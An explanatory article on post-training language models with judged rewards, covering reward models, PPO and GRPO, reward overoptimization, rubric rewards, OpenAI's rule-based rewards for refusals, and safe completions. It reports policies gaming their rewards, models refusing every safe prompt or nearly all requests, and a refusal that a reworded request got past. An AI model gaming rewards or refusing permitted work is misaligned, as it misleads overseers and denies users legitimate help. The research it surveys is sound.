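# Rule-based rewards and mixtures of specialized judges in language-model post-training

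## How a language model is trained against a judged reward

Post-training follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers use post-training to teach it to do these things. Much of this training uses rewards. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

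The reward can come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons to give a single score for overall quality. It can also come from written rules. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards and Meta's mixture of judges, both from 2024, a language model or a script checks an answer against separate requirements, and a formula turns the results into a reward. Anyone can read and change such rules. How the training works has a large effect on whether the rules are also harder to game than a learned score and on which cases they miss.

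### From demonstrations to a reward model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides present-day post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and resembles pretraining. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers word by word. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, training raises

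$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy assigns and $y_t$ is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, set the pattern for using such comparisons. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every ranking broke down into pairs with a winner and a loser. The reward model $r$ then learned to fit the pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties a difference in score to the chance that a person prefers one answer:

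$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 percent chance. Training moves the scores apart until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. How closely they can match is limited because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

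A comparison records which answer was preferred but not why. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to score answers by their length, and nobody can tell this by inspecting the trained network.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

With a reward in hand, the policy writes its own answers and learns from their scores. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximizes, token by token, the average of

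$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The advantage $A$ is positive if the answer's reward was higher than expected and negative if it was lower. When $A$ is positive, raising the token's probability raises the objective, but the clip stops this gain once $\rho$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, so the policy takes a small step each round.

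"Better than expected" needs an expectation, and PPO gets it from a value function, another network of roughly the policy's size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without that network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

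Four answers with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective, and makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This can happen in practice when a reward gives zero to every answer that fails a condition.

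Both methods usually carry a second restraint, the KL penalty. PPO runs subtract it from the reward:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. An answer loses reward if the policy now favors it but the reference model would rarely write it, and $\beta$ scales this penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. GRPO subtracts the divergence from the training objective instead of from the reward.

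The KL penalty exists because reward models are reliable mainly on answers like those they were trained on. Some recent work omits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests how policies exploit weak judges, using a judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. Each run took 300 GRPO steps of 32 prompts with eight answers per prompt, or 76,800 answers in total. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with tools, also omits the penalty, but its reward comes from a rule-based check of the answer. Without the penalty, clipping and the length of the run are the main limits on how far a policy can move toward whatever the judge rewards.

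### One answer under three rewards

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The policy generates a friendly, well-organized reply that explains how ibuprofen relieves pain, gives the usual adult dose and suggests asking a pharmacist if the headache lasts, but doesn't mention bleeding.

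A reward model gives the reply a single overall score, which may well be high because the reply's tone and layout resemble those of answers that people preferred.

A rule-based reward starts from propositions, yes-or-no statements about the answer. Let four of them carry weights: it explains how ibuprofen works (2), it gives the usual dose (2), it recommends a doctor or pharmacist (1), it warns of bleeding (5). A judge marks each as true ($g_k = 1$) or false ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is the share of the weight that the answer earns:

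$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The friendly reply earns 5 of 10 points, and so does a curt reply that contains only the bleeding warning. Because the score is the sum of the weights, the friendly reply's three minor merits make up for leaving out the warning, which was the one thing the person needed to know.

Treating the warning as a constraint prevents that trade, because the other points count only if the reply includes the warning. The following comparison of the two replies uses invented holistic scores.

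| Reply | Holistic score | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, only if the warning is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, no warning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Curt, warning only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Developers also have to choose how to combine the criteria into a single reward. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* distinguishes explicit aggregation, in which a formula combines separate verdicts, from implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives all the criteria with their weights and returns one number. Explicit aggregation gives finer control over each criterion, but the weights need tuning and can be fragile. Implicit aggregation leaves the weighing to a language model, which brings back some of the opacity that written rules were supposed to remove.

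### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it is meant to represent stops improving or declines. It can happen without intention, because the policy produces many varied answers, some score higher than they deserve, and training makes those more common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurement. Tracking true quality through a whole training run would have taken far too many human labels, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model as well. The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell.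 With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with the penalty's price). By this formula the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and at $e$ times that distance, about 2.7, the entire gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, hence a later and higher peak.

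Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length stops helping. In their runs, the KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

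These were GPT-3-era models, but the basic finding has held up. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Because of the logarithm, ten times the preference data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. They tested the law by picking or reweighting sampled answers, without full reinforcement learning, so it may not carry over exactly to PPO or GRPO. Leaving out the reward model doesn't help much either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), policies learned directly from the comparisons, and the 2022 formula still described how their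 win rates, as judged by GPT-4, changed with distance from the starting model.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

Gao's experiments treated the gold model's labels as the truth by design, so they could measure how far the proxy differed from those labels but not how far the labels differed from what people want. Rule-based rewards have the same two gaps, and written criteria make it possible to measure each separately.

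In the warfarin example, a judge error occurs if a reply says only that mixing medicines can be risky and the judge credits it with a bleeding warning. The criterion is right, but the verdict is wrong. A tested reply can also expose a missing criterion if it earns all four points but then recommends aspirin as the safer choice. Aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, but no proposition mentions alternatives, so even a judge that makes no errors awards full marks. A constraint prevents neither problem. It can even make a judge error worse, because one wrong verdict on the warning now makes every other point available.

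Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated judge errors from criteria missing from the rubric (the list of weighted criteria for a prompt). To find judge errors, they kept the answers and rubric fixed and had stronger judges check the same criteria. To find missing criteria, they compared strong judges who used the rubric with strong judges who rated the answers without it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks judge error during training by measuring the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. A consistently generous judge raises this share by a constant amount, so the sign of hacking is a share that grows during training. This measure cannot detect missing criteria because both judges use the same rubric.

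A better judge reduces judge errors but doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Wolfe expects detailed rubrics to lower the risk of reward hacking by making judging more reliable, which is plausible for hacking that exploits judge errors. Mahmoud and colleagues reply, in effect, that a rubric is still a stand-in for quality, and a policy can satisfy every line of it and still get worse.

### Written rules before 2024

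Both problems appeared in systems that preceded rule-based rewards. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent trained with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice." Annotators took one rule at a time, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and recorded whether they succeeded. A rule reward model learned to predict those labels, and the training reward added its average prediction across the rules to a preference score. This average has the weakness of any weighted sum, since breaking one of the 23 rules changes it by at most 1/23.

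Specific rules made the labels more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotators reached 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule, against 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. But when annotators probed for harm of any kind, they found harms that no specific rule covered in at least 19 of 566 dialogues, or about 3 percent. This is a lower bound because annotators may not think to probe for every kind of harm.

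At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) removed human labels for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. Their model answered harmful prompts, criticized its answers using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote them. They used the rewrites for supervised fine-tuning. A language model then compared pairs of answers under similar principles, such as choosing the one a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers trained a single preference model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, and used its score as the reward. Although the principles were explicit, the reward was again one learned score, and the policy hacked it. With too much training, the policy gave overly harsh replies, or answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

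Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that principles this general leave the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. Their rules name observable features, such as a short apology or judgmental language, and a language model checks for them in place of Sparrow's annotators. They also added the model's verdicts directly to the reward during reinforcement learning instead of distilling the rules into a reward model, which can lose part of what the rules specify.

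## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for refusing and complying

OpenAI tried a simpler version of this idea on GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), after training on human preferences, the model could still give advice on committing crimes, but it could also refuse innocuous requests or hedge too much. OpenAI attributed such faults partly to vague instructions for the people who compared responses. To correct them, it added a reward based on GPT-4's own judgments. GPT-4 used a multiple-choice rubric to classify each response as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a response with disallowed content, or a safe response that did not refuse. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing dangerous prompts and for answering prompts known to be safe.

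Mu and colleagues kept the extra reward but split the multiple-choice question into about twenty smaller ones. A judge answers these for each reply, and a fitted formula converts the answers into a number. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini.

### From written guidelines to propositions

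The method starts from two sets of written guidelines, a content policy and a behavior policy. The content policy defines which requests count as unsafe. The one used in the experiments has nine categories spanning erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and Mu and colleagues present it as an example that a production system would need to extend. The behavior policy assigns each category one of three response types.

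A hard refusal contains only a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It is the right response to a request for malware, for instance. A soft refusal is for people who say they want to harm themselves or ask how to do it. It should acknowledge their emotional state and gently encourage them to seek help, without describing methods. The third type, complying, means helping as fully as possible. Four of the nine categories cover only requests that touch on a dangerous subject but still deserve an answer, such as classifying a hateful sentence or writing a story whose main character dies by suicide. The scheme has no response type for requests that fall between these three.

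The researchers then broke the desired behavior into 21 propositions about features such as apologies, judgmental language, mentions of a law or usage policy, and suggestions of specific solutions. The same feature can count for or against an answer, depending on the type of response. For example, encouraging the user to get professional help is required in a soft refusal but is a flaw in a hard refusal.

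Written propositions also let developers override annotators' habits. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other regions. Under the rules for soft refusals, the ideal answer lists no such resources for any user, including Americans who could have used the number.

Combinations of propositions place each answer in one of five classes:

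1. ideal: the desired behavior with no flaws
2. minimum acceptable style: the desired behavior with minor flaws of style
3. unacceptable: the wrong behavior, but logical and free of disallowed content
4. illogical: a reply that does not follow from the conversation
5. disallowed: unsafe content somewhere in the answer

A refusal that cites company guidelines has a minor flaw of style, while one that scolds the user is unacceptable.

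### From verdicts to a reward

The judge is a language model fine-tuned only on helpful conversations, without safety examples. The researchers chose it because it labeled disallowed content more precisely. For each proposition, it receives the conversation, a description of the relevant guidelines, a few solved examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The probabilities it assigns to those two tokens give an estimate of how likely the proposition is to be true. A borderline apology can therefore score 0.6 instead of 0 or 1.

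The reward uses these estimates as features, along with the probability of each of the five classes. To get a class's probability, the method multiplies the probabilities of the propositions attached to it and rescales the results across the classes. A product of probabilities is close to 1 only if every factor is, so the "ideal" feature rewards an answer for meeting all its requirements together, which separate terms in a sum cannot do. Hard refusals have 20 features in all, soft refusals 23 and compliant answers 18.

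The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature, $w_i$ is its weight, and $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a helpful-only reward model, which was trained on comparisons that ranked answers by helpfulness and included no requests for unsafe content. The rules govern whether and how the policy refuses, while the reward model still rewards everything else that makes an answer good.

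The method needed few human labels. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand and used the labels to improve the judge's prompts. Of these answers, 268 were to prompts that called for compliance, 132 to prompts that called for a hard refusal, and 118 to prompts that called for a soft one. By the researchers' count, DeepMind's Sparrow needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

Larger judges also classified the labeled examples more accurately. Average accuracy across the propositions was 43.8 percent for the smallest of four judges, which is worse than a coin toss, then 68.1, 74.8 and 93.6 percent for the largest, a model comparable in size to GPT-4. These scores may be slightly too high because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same examples. The largest judge recognized insults 99.2 percent of the time, but its accuracy was lowest, at 82.9 percent, when judging whether an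 answer was complete and accurate. Of the 21 propositions, that one is the closest to a holistic judgment of quality. This fits the researchers' observation that language models classify specific features more accurately than they apply a long policy in one step, though the researchers don't report a direct measurement of the difference.

### Fitting the weights

The researchers generated the ranked answers used to set the weights. For each of about 6,700 safety-relevant prompts, a helpful-only model wrote four answers with specified traits. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, the model wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws such as moralizing or changing the subject, and one answer with the disallowed content. The judge, along with a moderation classifier and other filters, then checked each answer for the intended traits. If an answer failed, the model tried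 again. The traits determined the ranking, so nobody had to compare the answers by hand. The perfect answers also served as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

Fitting minimizes a hinge loss over pairs in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better answer scores at least one point higher than the other. Otherwise, it adds the shortfall. Training adjusts only the weights, keeping the reward model fixed, and takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

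For example, a user might request an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords. This example uses only three features, and all its numbers are invented. "Apologizes and declines" has a weight of 1, "judgmental" has a weight of −0.5, and "disallowed content" has a weight of −3.

| Answer | Reward model | Apologizes and declines | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Rule reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
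| Brief refusal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| The fraudulent email | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.75 | −0.75 |

The reward model gives the email the highest score, since the email is what the user asked for. Adding the rule reward reverses the order. The brief refusal now leads the email by 2.0 points and the scolding refusal leads it by 1.8, so neither pair adds to the loss. But the brief refusal leads the scolding one by only 0.2, and this pair adds 0.8. Both refusals apologize and decline, so changing the weight for doing so would not separate them, and the weight on "judgmental" has to change instead. At −1.5, the totals become 1.15 for the brief refusal, 0.15 for the scolding one and −0.85 for the email. Every lead is then at least one point, and the loss is zero.

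Increasing the weights beyond that point brings no benefit, and the fitting procedure includes weight decay, which pulls them toward zero. OpenAI says the aim is to enforce the safety preferences without changing the total reward more than needed, so that the reward model can still guide aspects such as writing style.

A small margin may not hold up during reinforcement learning, though. Suppose the policy writes a fraudulent email so polished that the reward model gives it 5 points. With the new weights its total is 2.15, above the brief refusal's 1.15. The fit ensures the right order only for answers like those in the fitting data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them. A polished enough email can thus outscore a refusal despite breaking a rule, which constraints such as Meta's are meant to prevent.

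The researchers could test the combined reward on held-out synthetic answers before any reinforcement learning. The helpful-only reward model alone did not separate perfect refusals from bad refusals or from disallowed content. With the rules and the largest judge, a flawed answer outranked the ideal one in 0.3 percent of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5 percent for soft refusals and 1.5 percent for compliance. About 300 prompts per category were enough for low error rates. This check is useful, but it is easier than scoring the policy's own answers, because the judge had already helped to screen the synthetic answers and the policy's answers are not screened.

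### Safety and over-refusal results

Mu and colleagues compared three models trained with PPO. The first learned only from helpfulness data, the second also learned from human safety data, and the third used the rules. To produce the safety data, annotators who had worked with the guidelines for months sampled four answers to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers then labeled the three models' answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They also ran automated tests on two public collections, using 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a set of real ChatGPT conversations, and 198 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

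| Measure (percent) | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation: no disallowed content | 93.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Human evaluation: safe prompts not refused | 98.1 | 84.7 | 97.0 |
| Human evaluation: F1 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| WildChat, not unsafe: rule-based metric | 69.3 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| WildChat, not unsafe: OpenAI moderation model | 73.7 | 99.0 | 95.9 |
| WildChat, not unsafe: Llama Guard 2 | 85.7 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
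| XSTest: not refused | 99.5 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The model trained on human data was safer. On WildChat, it gave about 2 unsafe answers per thousand by the rule-based metric, while the model trained with rules gave about 40. The other two classifiers, one of them Meta's Llama Guard 2, showed a smaller ratio, with 10 to 12 per thousand for the human-data model and 41 to 48 for the rules model. The paper's summary calls the two models' safety comparable, which understates the difference.

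The gain from the rules was less over-refusal. In the human evaluation, the human-data model refused 15.3 percent of the safe prompts, while the rules model refused 3.0 percent. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the human-data model apologized and declined, while the rules model answered. Scores on four general benchmarks were similar for all three models.

The headline figure of 97.1 is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages above it in the table. It gives safety and willingness equal weight, which is why the helpful-only model, at 95.8, scores higher than the one trained on human safety data. Anyone who thinks providing a working weapon recipe does more harm than refusing a harmless request would rank those two differently. The rules model leads the helpful-only model by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Its 5.4-point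 lead over the human-data model is clearer.

The human evaluation had 283 prompts that called for compliance but only 70 that called for a hard refusal. The difference between 97.3 and 100 percent on safety therefore comes from only a few answers, while the over-refusal result is based on many more prompts. The evaluators were members of the research team who knew the guidelines very well, and people outside the team might have judged some answers differently.

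An internal test had far more prompts, 1,338, and gave F1 scores of 94.4 for the rules, 91.1 for human data and 92.1 for helpful-only training. However, it scored answers with the same propositions that supplied the training reward, so if the policy learned to exploit a judge error, the test would probably repeat the error and count the result as a success. Mu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They used new prompts and converted the probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts, but neither step removes errors that the judge makes in both training and testing. Llama Guard 2 had no part in the training, so its WildChat figures are better evidence that the safety gain over the helpful-only model is real.

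### The first human-data model refused everything

The human-data model in these comparisons was a second attempt. The first refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, which also gave it a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the fault to the comparisons used to train the reward model. They had asked annotators for diverse answers but had not specified how often a safe prompt should come with a low-ranked refusal, and only a third of the safe prompts had one. Across the data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer, even though safety comparisons were only about 1 percent of its training data.

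The researchers discovered the problem only after a full PPO run. To fix it, they replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a handmade list of about 50, then retrained the reward model.

They argue that a direct rule reward avoids this fault because it skips the reward model. A reward model has to learn from examples how to score a refusal of a safe prompt, so its scores are unreliable where examples are missing. With rules, the judge checks each refusal as the policy produces it and immediately deducts points if the prompt was safe, so the penalty doesn't depend on a balanced set of examples.

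This is convincing for the fault in question. But the comparison is partly about how carefully the data was assembled, not just about the rules. The synthetic answers for fitting the weights were balanced because the researchers requested one of each kind, and they used the same method to repair the human data.

The direct reward also depends on identifying which response type a prompt calls for before any proposition is judged. In the rule-based runs, an automatic classifier did this. Human labels matched its output on 85 percent of the prompts it marked for compliance, 90 percent of those it marked for hard refusal and 96 percent of those it marked for soft refusal. If the classifier is wrong, the reward enforces the wrong set of rules and pushes the policy toward the wrong type of response, even if the judge makes no errors on the propositions.

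### Changing the judge, the weights and the reward model

Further experiments changed one part of the method at a time, using smaller policies trained with about 0.5 percent of the largest model's compute. The paper's appendix lists their scores, but the headings of its two safety columns appear to be swapped. According to the text, adding rules to the human-data reward model cut over-refusals by 16 percent, but in the appendix the corresponding rise of 16 points, from 75.3 to 91.7, is listed under the heading for avoiding unsafe content. Switching the headings also makes the other variants match the text, except for two rows for a model trained with outdated safety data, which match only under the printed headings. The table below switches the headings and omits those two rows.

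| Training (smaller policies, percent) | Not unsafe | Safe prompts not refused | Ideal hard-refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Human safety data | 99.3 | 75.3 | 93.8 |
| Human safety data, cut to 518 answers | 94.9 | 71.5 | 1.2 |
| Rules with fitted weights | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Rules added to the human-data reward model | 96.2 | 91.7 | 83.5 |
| Rules with hand-set weights | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
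| Rules with hand-set weights, ten times larger | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Rules without the reward model on safety prompts | 94.1 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| Rules without the synthetic demonstrations | 95.8 | 88.8 | 61.7 |
| Synthetic demonstrations without rules | 89.2 | 95.6 | 0.0 |

The model trained on 518 human-labeled answers, the same number that the rules required, refused more than a quarter of the safe prompts. That was 22 percentage points more than the model trained with the rules, though the researchers call the result slightly worse. The comparison is rough because different annotators labeled the two sets. The model trained on the full human data had a better refusal style than the rule-trained model, even though the test scored style by the rules' own propositions.

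As the judge grew, the policy refused fewer safe prompts, while safety stayed about constant. The reward's errors on synthetic answers suggest why. With the smallest judge, the reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33 percent of comparisons on safe prompts, but in only 5 percent on prompts that called for a hard refusal. It therefore taught the policy to refuse well but was often unreliable when the policy should have helped. A developer who tracked only the safety score could have mistaken the judge's errors for caution in the model.

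A judge with 44 percent accuracy could still support good rankings of refusals because fitting the weights can partly compensate for a judge's errors. A proposition that the judge usually gets backwards is still informative if its weight has the opposite sign. The second-largest judge was right only 29 percent of the time about whether an answer expressed an inability to comply, yet its error rate on hard refusals was 0.6 percent.

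To test whether fitting was worthwhile, Mu and colleagues also set weights by hand: 1 for the ideal class, 1/3 for acceptable style, −1/3 for unacceptable and illogical answers, and −1 for disallowed content. These weights made the policy fairly safe, but it almost never refused in the ideal style. Multiplying them by ten raised the rate of ideal-style refusals from 2.9 to 67.5 percent and safety to 98.6 percent, but also slightly increased over-refusals. This variant was nearly as safe as the human-data model and refused about half as many safe prompts (12.3 percent against 24.7). This comparison is better evidence for the rules than the headline F1 because the two models are almost equally safe, though it again relies on the internal metric.

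The effect of a weight also depends on the training algorithm. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes models that can look up safety rules before they answer. To discourage needless lookups, the researchers tried a penalty of 0.1 on sensitive prompts, where a good answer could earn 1.5. Within 50 steps, the policy had stopped looking up rules on those prompts. GRPO probably magnified the penalty because it scales rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a difference of 0.1 between otherwise equal answers counts as much as a difference of 1.

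Scoring the safety prompts with the rules alone, without the reward model, did surprisingly little harm. The share of safe prompts that the policy refused rose from 6.3 to 8.7 percent. The compliance rules also kept the policy helpful, because they penalize refusals and reward complete answers.

A reward without any such rule can sharply increase refusals. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model earned 1 point if a safety classifier passed both its reasoning and its answer, and 0 otherwise. Training made it almost perfectly safe but raised its refusal rate from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. In a second run, a helpfulness model supplied the reward, with scores capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent. Safety was 98.1 percent by one outside classifier but 86.5 percent by a stricter judge, which scored the safety-only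 run at 99.7 percent.

The 2026 work on looking up rules, by contrast, used no reward model for helpfulness. On a harmless but sensitive prompt, a safe answer earned 0.5, plus another 1.0 if it also complied. Reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO modified to discourage constant lookups cut the smallest model's average over-refusal rate from 16.3 to 6.0 percent and raised its safety score from 96.0 to 98.9. Qwen3Guard supplied both the main rewards and the final scores, so these results have the same weakness as OpenAI's internal test. To avoid this problem, the Qwen3Guard researchers used other models to measure safety.

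A reward therefore doesn't need a helpfulness model if another part of it discourages refusing safe requests. It may also matter which part scores which prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation classifier to score responses to harmful prompts and a general reward model for harmless ones, and reports a better balance between safety and refusal than with a single reward model for all prompts.

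### Rules for general quality

Refusals suit this method because a good one is short and follows a fixed form. Mu and colleagues doubt that the method would transfer easily to tasks such as writing a high-quality essay, where it is hard to list what makes the result good. They suggest using a reward model for qualities such as coherence and rules for specific demands, such as avoiding slang.

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, tried to extract rules for general quality from preference data. A reasoning model explained why the preferred answer in each of 256 comparisons was better, pulled rule-like statements out of its explanations and merged the duplicates. The resulting rules include keeping to the core of the query and asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. During GRPO training, a small judge checked every rule, and the reward was again a sum:

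$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i + r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies rule $i$, and $r_\theta$ is the learned reward model's score. In practice Wang and Xiong multiplied the rule term by 10 and subtracted 7.5, to bring it to the scale of the reward model. The subtraction cancels out in GRPO, but the factor of 10 gives the rules much more influence.

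On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the trained model won 21.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length. A model trained with plain GRPO and the same reward model won 15.1 percent. The judge gave credit for a rule only if the answer was also concise, so part of the gain may come from that requirement. When the researchers removed the rescaling, the concision requirement, or both, the win rate fell to between 14.5 and 16.5 percent, about the level of plain GRPO.

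The researchers also trained for a second pass over the data to see whether the policy would start to game its reward. After about 50 steps, plain GRPO's win rate on prompts like those in training began to fall. The win rate held steady in the run with rules, and also in a run without rules that had settings tuned to control length and a KL penalty five times as strong. On AlpacaEval, the run with rules finished about 5 points ahead of this tuned run. Each measurement used only 128 prompts, which leaves a standard error of three or four points, so the experiment gives modest support to the idea that adding rules slows reward hacking. It does not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the demand for concise answers.

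## Requests that refusal rules do not cover

OpenAI's three response types work best for requests that are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, but many requests are neither. A student and someone who wants to build a weapon might use the same words to ask how a virus infects cells. Safety researchers call such requests dual-use. If the request alone determines whether the model complies or refuses, the model will either give the attacker a full answer or refuse the student.

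The outcome can also depend on small changes in wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests, two questions that asked for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full, with a list of components. The second began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused in one sentence. In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first as a design calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive device. A user who was refused could have reworded the question and tried again.

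### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose training on what they call safe completions. The model helps as much as it can without breaking a written content policy, and the safety judgment applies to its answer. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5.

OpenAI also had to change its content policy. Under its earlier rules on illicit behavior, the model refused any prompt that sought, or came too close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new rules prohibit answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance by giving a procedure or helping with troubleshooting. Someone who asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves can now get a broad overview of commonly known methods. But if a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy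 would otherwise allow.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning that follows deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method. A reasoning model reads the content policy for the prompt's category, reasons about it in writing and answers. A judge removes the unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. The training examples include direct answers, high-level answers without operational detail, and refusals that give a short reason and suggest alternatives.

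During reinforcement learning, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that fully respects the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$ rises if the answer does what the user asked, but also if it serves the user indirectly, through a clear explanation or a useful alternative. The reward is the product:

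$$r = h \cdot s.$$

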